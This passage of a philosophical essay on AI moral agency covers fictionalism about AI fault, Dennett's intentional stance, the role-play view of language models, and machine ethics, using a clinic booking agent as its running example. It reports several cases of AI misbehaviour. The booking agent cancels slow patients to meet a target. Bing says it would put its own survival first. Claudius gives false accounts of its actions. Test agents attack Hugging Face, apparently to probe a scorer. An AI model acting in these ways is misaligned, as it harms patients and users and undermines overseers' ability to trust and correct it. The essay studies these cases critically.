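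Finlay (2006), in *Moral Fictionalism*, a review of Kalderon's book, doubts that people may stand firm so easily in moral disagreements. He reports that teaching moral issues has made him feel obliged to reconsider nearly every controversial view he holds. Friend (2008), in *Hermeneutic Moral Fictionalism as an Anti-Realist Strategy*, offers a different explanation of Edgar's stubbornness: Edgar may believe that there is a moral fact and that Bernice, though intelligent, cannot see the force of the reasons for it. Friend also points out that Kalderon's theory implies that people are wrong about their own minds, since they sincerely say they believe stealing is wrong. Stubborn disagreement seems rather weak evidence for such a surprising mistake.

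Joyce instead makes a recommendation, which philosophers call revolutionary fictionalism. He accepts that people now believe their moral claims, but for practical reasons he thinks error theorists should replace that belief with something like absorption in a film. A man who has decided to stop gambling because it will ruin him may recalculate the risk at the casino door, but if he thinks "it would be wrong", he stops calculating. Joyce presents this in *Yes to moral fictionalism; no to religious fictionalism* (2023) as an example of a more general pattern, in which people reach some goals only by not aiming at them directly.

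A fiction may be too weak to do this. In *Morality*, a review of Joyce's most recent book, Morris (2025) argues that someone who knows his moral rules exist only to serve his interests, and that he may revise them when they stop doing so, has less reason to obey them when tempted. In *The Second Revolution of Moral Fictionalism*, Gerritsen argues that changing from belief to make-believe would disrupt moral practice instead of preserving it. Morris also defends abolishing moral talk, partly because moral arguments have helped to start wars. But Joyce points out that fictionalism could keep only a small part of the benefits of moral belief and still be better advice than dropping moral talk or believing what one knows to be false.

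### The same options for machines

Howdle, in *Toward a ‘Strong AI’ Error Theory*, a set of slides for a talk, carries this debate over to AI. He suggests that many critics of AI hype are in effect error theorists. They think that ordinary talk about AI systems presupposes real minds and real agents, and that there are none. They then face the same choice as the moral error theorist:

| Option | What the clinic's staff do with "the agent was at fault" | For | Against |
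|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatism | Go on saying and believing it | Needs no re-education, and present habits are hard to change | Keeps the harms of false belief, and seems irrational |
| Fictionalism | Say it in scare quotes, knowing that it is a useful fiction | Reduces hype, error and manipulation | People easily slip back into belief |
| Abolitionism | Stop saying and thinking it | Removes most or all of those harms | May be psychologically impossible, and leaves no easy way to make sense of a complex system |

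Howdle doubts that people are already fictionalists about AI. He relies on work by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer, who reasoned that people who meant only metaphorically that a robot "knew" something would switch to a more cautious phrase, such as "had information", if offered one. People mostly did not switch. This counts against the idea that everyone is pretending, but some people plainly are, like the woman who toasted a robot and then turned to a friend to speak Danish. The hermeneutic claim may be true of some users and false of others, a possibility Joyce thinks hermeneutic fictionalists about any subject need to address.

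Someone who thinks that machines have minds could still want people to talk about them differently. Howdle finds this position in 1984 remarks by Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science. She saw no reason in principle why a computer could not have the same sorts of computational events as a human mind. But she warned that anyone who writes of a program's "freedom" without scare quotes is admitting the program to the moral universe.

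Abolishing moral talk about machines would do much less harm than abolishing moral talk altogether. A society that stopped using moral words could not say that anyone had done wrong, but clinic staff who stopped saying that the software did wrong could still say it of the manager, the company that sold the software, and each other. Joyce's fiction is also meant to influence the person who adopts it, such as the gambler at the casino door. A fiction about the booking agent assigns fault to something else, so it gives the staff no direct reason to behave better and has to be justified by some other benefit.

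### Fisher's theory

In *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, a paper for a 2025 workshop on trustworthy AI, Fisher treats the main benefit of fictionalism as practical. He argues that people will leave more and more responsibility gaps open unless they explicitly recognise AI agents as fictional. In his view, an AI system is a tool in reality but a moral agent in the fiction, where people can hold it accountable for its decisions.

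Fisher gets this result with a story operator, the phrase "according to the fiction" placed in front of a claim. Some philosophers use it to talk about possible worlds without believing that any exist besides our own. Fisher uses it for AI agents, so "The booking agent wronged those patients" becomes "According to the fiction, there is a booking agent that wronged those patients." He says that in reality there are no AI agents, by which he seems to mean that no AI system is an individual with intentions, virtues or responsibilities. He accepts that the software produces true statements and has real effects. On this point he compares AI agents to historical fiction, which readers can use to learn about a period, rather than to Dickens's stories about Scrooge.

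Fisher thinks that when developers give the agent a persona, goals and limits, they create a fictional individual, much as a novelist does. This would help the clinic's staff, whose log was compatible with both a callous clerk and a careless one. If the developers' documentation specifies what the clerk knows, the staff no longer have to choose. But then the company that would otherwise face the blame also decides who deserves it in the fiction. Fisher leaves the details to designers and regulators together. He also allows the fiction to state that the agent is not responsible, so that everyone knows to look to the designer, the deployer or the user.

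Everyone who hears the fictional statement has to know that it is fictional, or the speaker will have asserted it. Joyce explains that what a speaker asserts depends on conventions shared with the listener as well as on the speaker's private attitudes. He imagines Bob, an atheist who finds it comforting to pretend that God exists. If Bob tells religious friends "God loves you" without explaining that he is pretending, he has asserted it, whatever he was thinking. Similarly, if the clinic writes to patients that "our booking agent was responsible" and they don't know about the fiction, the clinic has asserted something false. Fisher therefore wants the terms "AI agent" and "AI chatbot" to stand for a fictional individual by general convention, and wants this definition written into laws and technical standards.

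Even an explicit convention can be forgotten over time. Finlay mentions an objection to Kalderon, adapted from the philosopher Joshua Gert. If one generation kept up moral talk as a fiction but never told their children, the children would learn it as fact. New staff at the clinic could likewise learn "the agent was at fault" from their colleagues as fact, unless someone keeps explaining the convention.

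Fisher's main example is an AI system that advises a psychiatrist. He worries that the psychiatrist and the patient will both treat the AI as an oracle, so that the psychiatrist defers to its judgment and the patient doesn't question it. If the patient then gets the wrong drug, the psychiatrist didn't really make the decision, and the AI can't be morally responsible in the way a person can. Fisher thinks it would help if everyone understood from the start that they were engaged in psychiatric make-believe with a fictional provider of care. They would be less likely to see the AI as an oracle, and would treat its advice as part of a collaboration. The psychiatrist and the system of care would take responsibility for the fictional provider and its outputs.

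Fisher's other example is a grief bot, a chatbot that imitates someone who has died. A family could use one as part of a ritual, perhaps within a religious institution, after agreeing that the bot is a fictional character and not the dead relative. Mourners could have real feelings towards the character and would be less likely to stay attached to it for too long. Fisher concedes that some people would fail to separate the character from the relative, and thinks that those most affected by the death should probably not use a grief bot.

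### From fictional fault to a real duty

Suppose the clinic's staff all understand and adopt Fisher's theory. They agree that, according to the fiction, the agent is responsible for the cancellations. It doesn't follow that anyone has to do anything. Maslen (2006), in *Fictionalism in Metaphysics*, points out that saying "according to the Peter Rabbit story, there is a talking rabbit" doesn't commit the speaker to the existence of one. For the same reason, saying who is responsible in a story doesn't mean that anyone owes anything.

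Extending the story doesn't create a real duty to make up for the loss. The staff could add that, in the fiction, whoever is responsible for a loss must apologise and make it good, and then infer that the agent must do so in the fiction. Both statements are still about the fiction. Even if the imaginary clerk pays compensation in the story, a real patient with diabetes still has no appointment.

To get from the fiction to a real duty, the clinic needs a further rule that is not part of the fiction. For example, the director could decide that whenever the agent is at fault in the fiction, the clinic must offer the patient a new appointment within a week and pay her travel costs. She could also decide that the software company must correct whatever caused the problem. Such a rule applies to people and organisations, and it needs the authority of a contract, a policy or a law. Once it exists,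 though, the fiction begins to look unnecessary:

1. If the software cancels an appointment without asking the patient, then according to the fiction the agent is at fault.
2. If according to the fiction the agent is at fault, the clinic must offer a new appointment and pay the patient's travel costs.
3. Therefore, if the software cancels an appointment without asking the patient, the clinic must offer a new appointment and pay the patient's travel costs.

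The conclusion doesn't mention fault or fiction. The director could have adopted it as a rule from the start, and the patients would have received the same.

People also tend to abandon a pretence when something serious happens. Joyce gives the example of an actor who stops performing as soon as someone in the audience shouts "Fire!", and says that moral fictionalists would probably prefer their own fiction to lack this feature. This is awkward for Fisher too, because questions of responsibility come up mostly after something has gone wrong. A patient who missed a cancer check because of a cancelled appointment will probably not want to play along with the fiction, and she will ask which person is going to deal with the problem.

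Fisher's psychiatric case has the same structure. The psychiatrist and the system of care fill the responsibility gap by taking responsibility, and a hospital could require that without any fiction. Its policy might state that the psychiatrist must review every recommendation and answer for every prescription, and that the hospital must compensate patients harmed by the AI's advice. Fisher describes taking responsibility as a practice that people construct. That seems right, but then the practice fills the gap, and the fiction is at most a reason for adopting it.

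Fisher uses the fiction for two different purposes. In his general theory, it lets people say that the agent is responsible, so that there is something to hold to account. In the psychiatric case, it reminds them that the agent is not a real provider, which makes them less inclined to hold it responsible and more inclined to look to the psychiatrist and the hospital. The grief bot's fictional status is also a reminder that the dead relative is not there. Both examples support using fiction as a warning, but they don't show that anyone gains by calling the agent responsible, even within the fiction. A psychiatrist who hears that the agent was responsible might well conclude that she was not.

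A defender of Fisher could reasonably reply that nobody could write out a complete set of rules like the one in line 3. Suppose the clinic forbids the software to cancel appointments without asking. Six months later, the software offers patients who need interpreters only 7 a.m. appointments, when no interpreter is on duty. The rule about cancellations doesn't cover this, but anyone who pictures a human clerk doing it will see at once that he is treating those patients unfairly, so a rule that refers to the clerk's fault would apply. The fiction lets the staff use what they know about decent clerks in situations that no one foresaw.

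It may also help them to recognise that something wrong has happened. The manager set an ordinary target, the company delivered what the clinic had ordered, and the receptionist was the first to notice the problem. If an investigator asks only which of these people behaved badly, she may find no one and blame bad luck. If she also asks what a clerk would have had to answer for, she can list singling out patients with complicated needs, warning none of them, and consulting nobody. She can then ask who should make sure that each of these doesn't happen again.

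This reply gives the fiction a use, but a more limited one than Fisher claims. The investigator is using an imaginary clerk as a standard of comparison. She can do that by asking what a human clerk would have been at fault for, without saying that the software is responsible, even within a fiction. She still needs a rule for who pays. If the amount depends on whether the clerk was callous or merely careless, whoever writes the fiction also decides how much the patients get, so the clinic would be wise to settle that question before anything goes wrong. Fisher does not claim to have tested whether the fiction makes psychiatrists more careful or investigations more thorough.

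### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

Fisher's theory depends on a sharp contrast between what an agent is and what people pretend it is. Some philosophers think this contrast matters less than he supposes. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), John Danaher argued that if a robot consistently behaves like beings we already agree have moral status, we should grant it the same status. He calls this view ethical behaviourism. His main argument for it is that behaviour is our only evidence about other people too, since nobody can observe another person's pain directly.

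Danaher made this argument about moral status, mainly with moral patients in mind. Fisher takes it to imply that some AI agents are moral agents whom people can hold accountable. The argument can be extended in that way, but it would have to rely on different behaviour. A dog's yelping and limping are good evidence that it is a moral patient, but no evidence that it is a moral agent. Evidence of agency would be the conduct of a responsible person, such as refusing an improper order, explaining the refusal, and treating similar patients better after a complaint. One well-phrased apology from the booking agent would not be nearly enough. If the agent did behave like a responsible person in all these ways, then under an extended ethical behaviourism the staff should treat it as one, without pretence.

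Fisher objects that behaviourism failed as a theory of mind. Mental states cause behaviour, so they can't be the same as behaviour, and behaviourists never gave a convincing account of sensations. This is a good objection to the claim that having a mind is just behaving in certain ways, but Danaher doesn't need that claim. He can say that behaviour is our evidence for moral status and leave open what produces it.

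Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp have raised a more serious objection from virtue ethics, the tradition that judges acts by what a person of good character would do. As Fisher reports it, a virtuous person acts for the right reasons and with the right feelings, and knows why she is acting. Two clerks might offer the same fair appointments, one because he cares about the patients and the other because he expects an audit. Danaher could reply that the difference would eventually show in their behaviour, for instance when the audits stop. That reply is reasonable for human clerks, who rarely manage to pretend for years, but it is less convincing for a machine whose developers trained it to behave this way, because the training may explain the behaviour without any of the motives that usually lie behind it.

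### Coeckelbergh's virtual responsibility

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, also starts from the difficulty of knowing other minds, but draws a different conclusion. He thinks no one can be certain that another person, even a defendant in court, meets the usual conditions for responsibility, such as acting freely and knowing what one is doing. In practice, judges and everyone else rely on how the person appears to them and how well they can imagine her situation. He therefore proposes "virtual" agency and responsibility, which people ascribe based on appearance. On his view, people are justified in ascribing them to a machine to the extent that it appears to them as a moral agent, whatever is going on inside it.

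Coeckelbergh's virtual responsibility differs from Fisher's fictional responsibility because it applies to humans too. A manager who follows Fisher knows that the clerk isn't real and pretends that he is, while one who follows Coeckelbergh leaves the question open for both the booking agent and the receptionist.

Virtual responsibility calls only for virtual blame and punishment. Designers could build a robot that looks unhappy when people scold it but does not suffer. Punishing it could satisfy a wish for revenge without hurting anyone, but Coeckelbergh doubts that a society should encourage such wishes, and he suspects that virtual punishment would make it less humane. In practice, he takes the more conventional view that people should blame users and designers when something goes wrong, because robots at the time did not appear to people as moral agents. He holds that it is up to the users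 and designers to show that they were not responsible.

The difficulty is what counts as an appearance. A court may change its mind about a defendant when a brain scan reveals a tumour, even if he seemed perfectly responsible in the witness box. If appearance means only the impression someone makes in conversation, the court is wrong to pay attention to the scan. If the scan is also an appearance, as Coeckelbergh could answer, then so are the booking agent's source code and training records. But people who study those are investigating what the machine is really like, which his theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

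If appearance means the impression a machine gives in conversation, his practical advice also becomes unstable. He wants people to blame users and designers until someone builds a machine that appears to be a moral agent. He wrote that in 2009, before machines could discuss their own mistakes in fluent prose. A company can now train a system to weigh reasons aloud, accept fault and promise to do better. On his theory, that might be enough for the system to share the responsibility, in which case the designers would look less responsible because of how they trained it to talk.

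### Gunkel's relational view

The American philosopher David Gunkel, whose books include *Robot Rights* (2018), follows the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas in thinking that we encounter and respond to others before we work out what they are. He rejects the idea that we should find out what properties a being has before deciding how to treat it. On this relational view, moral standing arises from how people and machines live together. Fisher's question of whether the agent is really responsible or only fictionally so would then come too late, because the staff's dealings with the agent would already have begun to settle its moral standing.

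Gunkel's argument is mainly about which beings can have rights or a claim on our concern, so it applies more directly to moral patients than to moral agents. A relational account of responsibility would have strange results in the clinic. The receptionist has chatted with the agent every day for a year and treats it as a colleague, while the patients know it only as the sender of a cancellation notice. If relationships determine responsibility, the agent may be answerable to her but not to the people it harmed.

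Critics of the relational view object that it leaves no room for a community to be wrong. Slaveholders had long-established relationships with the people they enslaved, and those relationships were the problem. Gunkel can reply that slaveholders also appealed to properties, claiming that the people they enslaved lacked reason or other qualities that morality required. They did, which is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who lists qualifications for moral standing. But abolitionists could refute those claims, which was possible only because what enslaved people were like did not depend on how slaveholders treated them.

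## Explaining and predicting a machine by giving it motives

The clinic's manager may only want to know what the booking agent will do next week, not whether it is responsible for anything, even in a fiction. A quick way to guess is to consider what it wants. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by crediting it with beliefs, desires and enough rationality to act on them. He thought it was more than a pretence, because it works only where there is a real pattern to find.

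### Three ways to predict a chess program

Someone playing against a chess program could predict its next move by working out what the computer's circuits will do under the laws of physics, which Dennett called taking the physical stance. She could also take the design stance, assume that the program works as its programmers intended, and follow the code to see which move it will choose. Most players instead take the intentional stance. They assume that the program wants to win and knows the position, so if they leave a queen undefended, they expect to lose it.

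The physical stance gives the most reliable predictions and the intentional stance the least, but more reliable predictions take more work. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, imagined a chess computer built from squares on a vast grid that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Someone could predict its next move perfectly by following a few trillion squares through a few hundred thousand steps. She could instead work out White's best move, which takes a minute but sometimes gives the wrong prediction. Dennett thought that in chess the intentional stance usually rules out only about 90 per cent of the legal moves, so a player whose opponent has thirty moves still has about three to consider.

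The manager has the same choice with the booking agent:

| Stance | What she needs | What she can predict | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The exact state of the servers and everything that affects them | Every output, and also a crash from an overheated processor | More calculation than anyone could do |
| Design | The software's instructions, and the assumption that it follows them | Tonight it will again cancel patients whose consultations average over 25 minutes | Access to the instructions, and a wrong answer if there is a bug |
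| Intentional | The target she set, and what the agent can find in the records | If she forbids cancellations, it will find another way to see fewer slow patients | She won't know which way or when, and may be wrong altogether |

If the agent is based on a language model, the design stance may not help the manager much. Its developers trained a network on examples instead of writing the rules by which it chooses each word, so nobody can look them up. But the intentional stance fails when the machine breaks down. If the agent books forty people for 30 February, no motive will explain the error, and she needs a technician to find the cause.

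### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and critics objected for opposite reasons. Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were only useful fictions, while Fred Dretske thought they were perfectly real. Dennett answered by explaining what makes a pattern real. He printed grids of 900 black and white dots, made by adding varying amounts of random speckle to five black bars. Someone sending an exact copy of a grid can list all 900 dots or write "ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions". If the second message is shorter, the bars are a real pattern, even if nobody has noticed them. In one grid, Dennett added so much speckle that the second message was no shorter, and he no longer counted the bars as a pattern.

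Beliefs and desires shorten descriptions of behaviour in the same way. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, but nobody could do it by tracing light from the brick through his eyes and nerves to his muscles. Astrologers also claim to see patterns in what people do, but, as Dennett remarked, nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns.

By this standard, the manager may have been too quick to give the agent a motive. On the first morning, "it cancels patients who take over 25 minutes" covers all 43 cancellations, and adding that it wants shorter waits doesn't make her explanation any simpler. Suppose that by the spring it has also refused requests for long consultations, offered patients who need interpreters only 7 a.m. appointments, and referred people with several illnesses to another clinic. She can now list four rules or mention one motive, and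 the motive also suggests what a fifth rule might be. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought that talk of beliefs and desires was legitimate only when it unified episodes that otherwise had little in common. He hoped this condition would stop Dennett from crediting thermostats with beliefs. According to *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books, Dennett was willing to do so if it helped people predict what thermostats would do.

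A fictionalist can agree that the pattern is real and still say that the motive is make-believe. Describing Italy as a boot helps people find Crotone because Italy really has that outline, even though it isn't a boot. Similarly, the agent's bookings may have the pattern that a wish for short waits would produce, even if the agent has no such wish. Dennett could reply that we know how a boot differs from Italy, since a boot can be worn, but that it is much less clear what a wish has beyond the right pattern of behaviour. Jerry Fodor thought that a wish also needs a matching structure inside the head. The manager can plan next week without settling this, because both sides expect the agent to do the same things. The disagreement matters only if she wants to conclude something else from the motive, such as that the agent deserves a reprimand.

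### Language models as role-players

Unlike chess programs, chatbots often talk at length about what they want. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest that people understand such talk as part of a role. They write mainly about base models, which have learned to continue human text but haven't been trained further to behave like assistants. To make a chatbot from a base model, developers put a hidden passage before the conversation that introduces a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model then continues the text as such a character probably would. In Mallory's theory the user pretends, whereas here the model plays the part, and people can describe what the character thinks and wants without attributing those thoughts and wants to the model.

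The model is closer to an improviser than to an actor who has studied a part. Shanahan and his co-authors explain why with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot typically gives answers that are consistent with one another and names an object only at the end. If the user asks it to generate the last answer again, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, which it could not do if it had picked one at the start. They think the model likewise has a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on.

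They also use role play to distinguish kinds of false statement. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may keep saying that France are the champions, in which case it is playing an honest person with old information. A model that is making things up will tend to give a different answer each time it is asked. A deceptive character may give one person the same answer repeatedly, but its story has to change with what the listener knows. A dishonest car dealer, for example, would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. An investigator could expose the dealer by playing both buyers and comparing the answers.

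The receptionist could try this by asking the booking agent ten times, in separate copies of the same conversation, why it cancelled the appointments. If it gives ten different reasons, she should ignore them all. Even if it gives the same reason each time, that reason may be false, so she has to check it against the log.

Shanahan and colleagues warn against looking for a hidden schemer behind the characters a chatbot plays. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user in 2023 that it would probably choose its own survival over his, it was continuing a kind of dialogue common in human writing and science fiction. They call this "role-play all the way down", but they don't find it very reassuring, because a model with access to email or a bank account can do real damage while playing a part.

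### Shevlin's missing actor

When an improviser's character sounds furious, the audience can explain it by what the improviser intends. Readers can predict what a character in a novel will do because the author, who has a mind, has worked out how such a person would behave. Henry Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, argues that the role-play view leaves this person out. If there is no mind behind a chatbot's character, something else has to explain why people can predict it from its supposed beliefs and desires. (He also doubts that users can stay detached from systems that companies design to make them forget the pretence.)

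Shevlin directs the objection at a view he calls "mere roleplay", which he adapts from Shanahan and colleagues. On this view, language models have no mental states, but people may describe them as if they did. He contrasts it with the "mindless machines" view, which holds that even describing them this way is inappropriate, and with his own suggestion that language models may be "minimal cognitive agents".

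A defender of mere roleplay can answer that the minds belong to the people who wrote the training text. Those writers described many people who wanted things and tried to get them, and the model has learned how such stories go. Shevlin compares this to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a drawing or story after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The result usually makes some sense, although nobody planned it. He thinks the comparison suits base models, which tend to drift from one voice to another, but doesn't explain why today's assistants have stable characters and purposes.

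Perhaps, then, the developers are the actor, since they trained the model to present a particular persona. This would explain the stability, but Shevlin points out that assistants also interpret users' photographs, search the web and cooperate with other agents. The developers didn't know what would be in the photographs. Nobody at the company that sold the booking agent had heard of the clinic's patients either, so something in the system must have connected their records with the manager's target.

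Shevlin suggests that AI systems may have a modest kind of real belief and desire. He distinguishes shallow mental states, which people attribute on the basis of stable behaviour, from deep ones, which depend on how a particular body or brain works. Nausea is deep, so a chatbot that claims to feel sick is almost certainly only playing a part. Belief is shallower. If a friend never eats meat and campaigns against factory farms, we say she believes eating meat is wrong without needing to examine her brain.

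This seems to make the chess program a believer too. Shevlin replies that its "beliefs" concern only chess, while those of a language model cover almost every subject people write about and can combine to produce new conclusions. He accepts that a model's beliefs differ from ours, since it loses much of what it picks up in a conversation when the conversation ends. But human beliefs vary too. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, yet don't seem to work out what else would have to be true if that were so. Shevlin would therefore treat belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how readily a state responds to evidence and how widely it influences other conclusions.

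Successful predictions do need an explanation, as the objection says, but the explanation need not be a mind. Saying that a chess program "wants to win" predicts its moves because the program searches for winning moves, and there is no actor behind it. Dennett observed that birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics although nothing in the bird represents those principles, because selection preserved the designs that worked. Training might likewise preserve whatever makes a model's output fit a helpful character. This answer is quite good for short conversations but gets weaker as systems do longer and more varied work. Whatever keeps track of new facts and adjusts plans to them is then doing much of what beliefs do in people, and at some point refusing to call it belief may be only a choice of words.

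Experiments can at least show whether a motive explains a system's behaviour across situations or only in one. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a pupil who does well on his own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's, so the tutor starts to suspect that he has memorised the answers. The manager could run a similar test by rewording the target, or by asking for short waits in a month when slow patients are not causing the delays. If the agent still removes slow patients, she attributed the wrong motive to it. But a single failure may have another cause. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks rather than letter by letter, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

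### Whether the character has a mind

In *What's it like to be a chat?* (2026), Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street look for the mind in the character instead of the actor. They imagine two friends, Roberta and Callum, playing Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta, who is polite and kind, plays the Ruthless Queen. If Callum tries to predict the Queen from what he knows about Roberta, he will constantly be wrong. He has to track what the Queen wants, so by Dennett's standard her desires are a real pattern, distinct from Roberta's. Keeling and Street conclude that the Queen has a mind.

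They think a chatbot's character can have one for the same reason. If Roberta went home and a language model played the Queen from a transcript of the game, the Queen would still be scolding Cadenza. In a chat, the user and the model each update their picture of the character as the conversation goes on. Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, is different because it never responds. Frodo Baggins may not qualify either, because *The Lord of the Rings* doesn't change in response to what its readers expect.

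Keeling and Street's main opponent is Jonathan Birch, who argues that the lasting companion in a chat is an illusion. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, with only the text of the conversation to connect them. Birch compares this to a patient who sees a new doctor at every appointment, since even detailed notes don't turn the new doctor into the old one. Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of one model resemble each other far more than two doctors do. They add that the character exists in the conversation between user and model, so it can survive a change of machine.

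The argument depends on the view that a thing has a mind if treating it as having one allows efficient and accurate predictions. Keeling and Street acknowledge that many philosophers think a mind takes more than this, and leave that dispute aside. They also take no position on whether the characters are conscious. If they are right, there are four minds at Roberta and Callum's table. Most people would probably see that as a reason to think that having a mind takes more than being predictable.

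Their account also fits the booking agent's apology better than it fits the cancellations. When the agent said it was sorry, the receptionist was there, with her own idea of the clerk and what he ought to say. Nobody was there to help create him at 2.10 a.m., when the agent cancelled 43 appointments. If the clerk exists only in conversation, it is hard to see how he could have cancelled them on his own.

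### When a machine describes its own motives

The manager inferred the agent's motive from what it did, which is usually safer than asking it. Shevlin describes an experiment in which Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, had a copy of Claude nicknamed Claudius run a real vending-machine business in its offices. Claudius managed the accounts badly. It also claimed to have visited an address in person to arrange restocking, and said it would deliver goods to customers while wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie".

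Anyone who used this announcement to predict Claudius's behaviour would have been wrong, because Claudius had no body and could not wear a blazer or deliver goods in person. Role play explains the announcement much better, since shopkeepers visit suppliers, wear jackets and hand over goods, and a model playing a shopkeeper may borrow those details. The same experiment might still support a different motive, such as a wish to please customers, if that helped explain a whole series of bad deals. The manager should be equally careful if the booking agent tells her that it cares deeply about patients with complex needs, and she can test that claim by checking who gets the appointments.

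Investigators also use motives to explain what AI agents have done. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would mark the agents' work, and contrasted this with stealing the answers. The two motives support different predictions, because a system trying to understand the scorer still has a reason to look around after it finds the answers, while a system trying to get the answers does not.

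The investigators were cautious about their findings because they concentrated on about a week of activity, lacked records of a small part of it, and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. One of them also wrote about the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a reader of a copy on another site suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task. This explanation also gives the system a motive, but a much vaguer one. It would fit an attempt to steal the answers just as well, so it is harder to refute and less useful for preventing the next attack.

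### From prediction to blame

We can predict very well that a chess program will take a queen by saying that it "wants to win", but nobody blames it for the capture. The prediction requires only that the program's moves fit that goal. On Semler's account, moral agency also requires responding to moral reasons and understanding them, so we can predict a system's behaviour perfectly by giving it a motive even if it does neither.

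In the clinic, successful predictions may be slight evidence against moral agency. Suppose the manager assumes that the agent cares only about waiting times, and her predictions are right every week. She correctly predicts that the man with unstable diabetes and the woman whose biopsy result has just come back will lose their appointments because they take too long. A decent clerk would have made exceptions for them, and her predictions would have been wrong. The better she can predict the agent from one narrow aim, the less sign there is that anything else matters to it.

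It would be more impressive if she could predict the agent by assuming that it wants to be fair. But the company might have made such predictions work by reserving a fifth of all appointments for slow patients, and then the agent would seem fair until a week when a fifth was not enough. She would have to see what it did that week, and whether it could explain what was wrong with keeping to the quota.

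Shevlin thinks that if a model misleads people in a stable way across many situations, we may be justified in saying that it deceives them, even if we haven't solved the problem of consciousness. But he concedes that such judgments may not support the more demanding trust we place in full moral agents. They may not support blame either, since a fox can deceive a hound without doing anything wrong.

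The motives we attribute to an agent may also be definite enough to predict its behaviour but too indefinite to justify blaming it. Dennett thought that two people could interpret someone's behaviour differently, both predict it well for years, and still disagree about a matter of life and death, with no deeper fact to settle which of them had found the person's real beliefs. He was content to let each observer choose the more convenient interpretation. The manager can do that while planning next week's appointments, because the callous clerk and the careless one would book the same patients. But if she wants to reprimand the agent, she has to say whether it was callous or merely careless, and she can't work that out from her predictions.

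## Building machines that behave as if they were moral

The manager can't tell from her predictions whether the booking agent was callous or careless, but an engineer replacing it doesn't need to know. The clinic wants software that treats slow patients as a decent clerk would, and the engineer can aim for that behaviour without deciding whether any machine could really be decent. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on projects like this since at least the mid-2000s, in a field called machine ethics.

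### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of "ethical agent". An ethical impact agent is any machine whose effects matter morally. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, give the example of a kettle that can burn someone's hand, and remark that calling it an "agent" makes little sense. An implicit ethical agent behaves well because its designers built it to, although nothing in it represents a moral consideration. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right amount without any concept of honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and uses them to choose, much as a chess program represents the board and the legal moves. A full ethical agent does this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something).

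The clinic's present software is an ethical impact agent. The engineer could make it an implicit ethical agent by preventing it from cancelling appointments without a staff member's agreement. To make it an explicit ethical agent, she would have to get it to represent the fact that a man with unstable diabetes has a strong claim to be seen soon, and to weigh that claim against the waiting times. Moor thought engineers should aim for explicit ethical agents, which would be useful and would not need to be conscious.

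Formosa and Ryan think someone could already build a crude machine that behaves as if it were moral. Their example is a self-driving car that, when it can't avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group to maximise total happiness. The car would handle only one kind of moral problem, and they expect early systems would all be similarly narrow.

Language models are harder to classify. Formosa and Ryan allow that a neural network trained on ethical data could be an explicit ethical agent if it adjusts its behaviour to new situations. But nobody wrote moral concepts into the network, so the engineer can't look for them in the code. Two systems might make the same bookings, one because it represents what patients need and the other because it has learned a cue that usually accompanies need, such as the length of a patient's file.

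### Functional morality

Wallach and Allen's functional morality avoids this difficulty because it defines the goal by behaviour. In *Moral Machines* (2009), they set aside "true" morality, the kind people have, and argued that only equivalent behaviour can matter for practical design purposes.

They compared machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations. A hammer has neither. An autopilot has considerable autonomy but hardly any moral sensitivity. MedEthEx, a program that advises on problems in medical ethics, is morally sensitive but does almost nothing on its own. On these scales the booking agent resembles the autopilot, because the clinic let it act overnight without supervision and gave it only waiting times to consider.

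The engineer can make the system more morally sensitive from the top down, by choosing a moral theory or a set of rules and coding it. She can also work from the bottom up, by training the system on thousands of bookings that experienced receptionists judged fair or unfair. Wallach and Allen favoured a mixture. At the clinic, she might train the system on the receptionists' judgments but add a fixed rule that it must never cancel a cancer check.

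### Ten criteria for simulated moral agency

With either method, she still has to decide when the system is good enough. *Black Box Deployed* proposes ten criteria for language models that simulate moral agency, assuming that they don't have it. The criteria are meant for systems whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so most of them concern what a system does. The last column below applies them to the clinic.

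| Criterion | What it requires | What it might mean at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Behaviour within the range that people could defend on moral grounds | Clinicians who don't know who made the bookings rate them as highly as a good clerk's |
| Context sensitivity | Adjustment to morally relevant details | A patient who needs an interpreter gets a longer appointment |
| Normative integrity | Consistent values, and resistance to bias in the training data | Patients with foreign names wait no longer than others |
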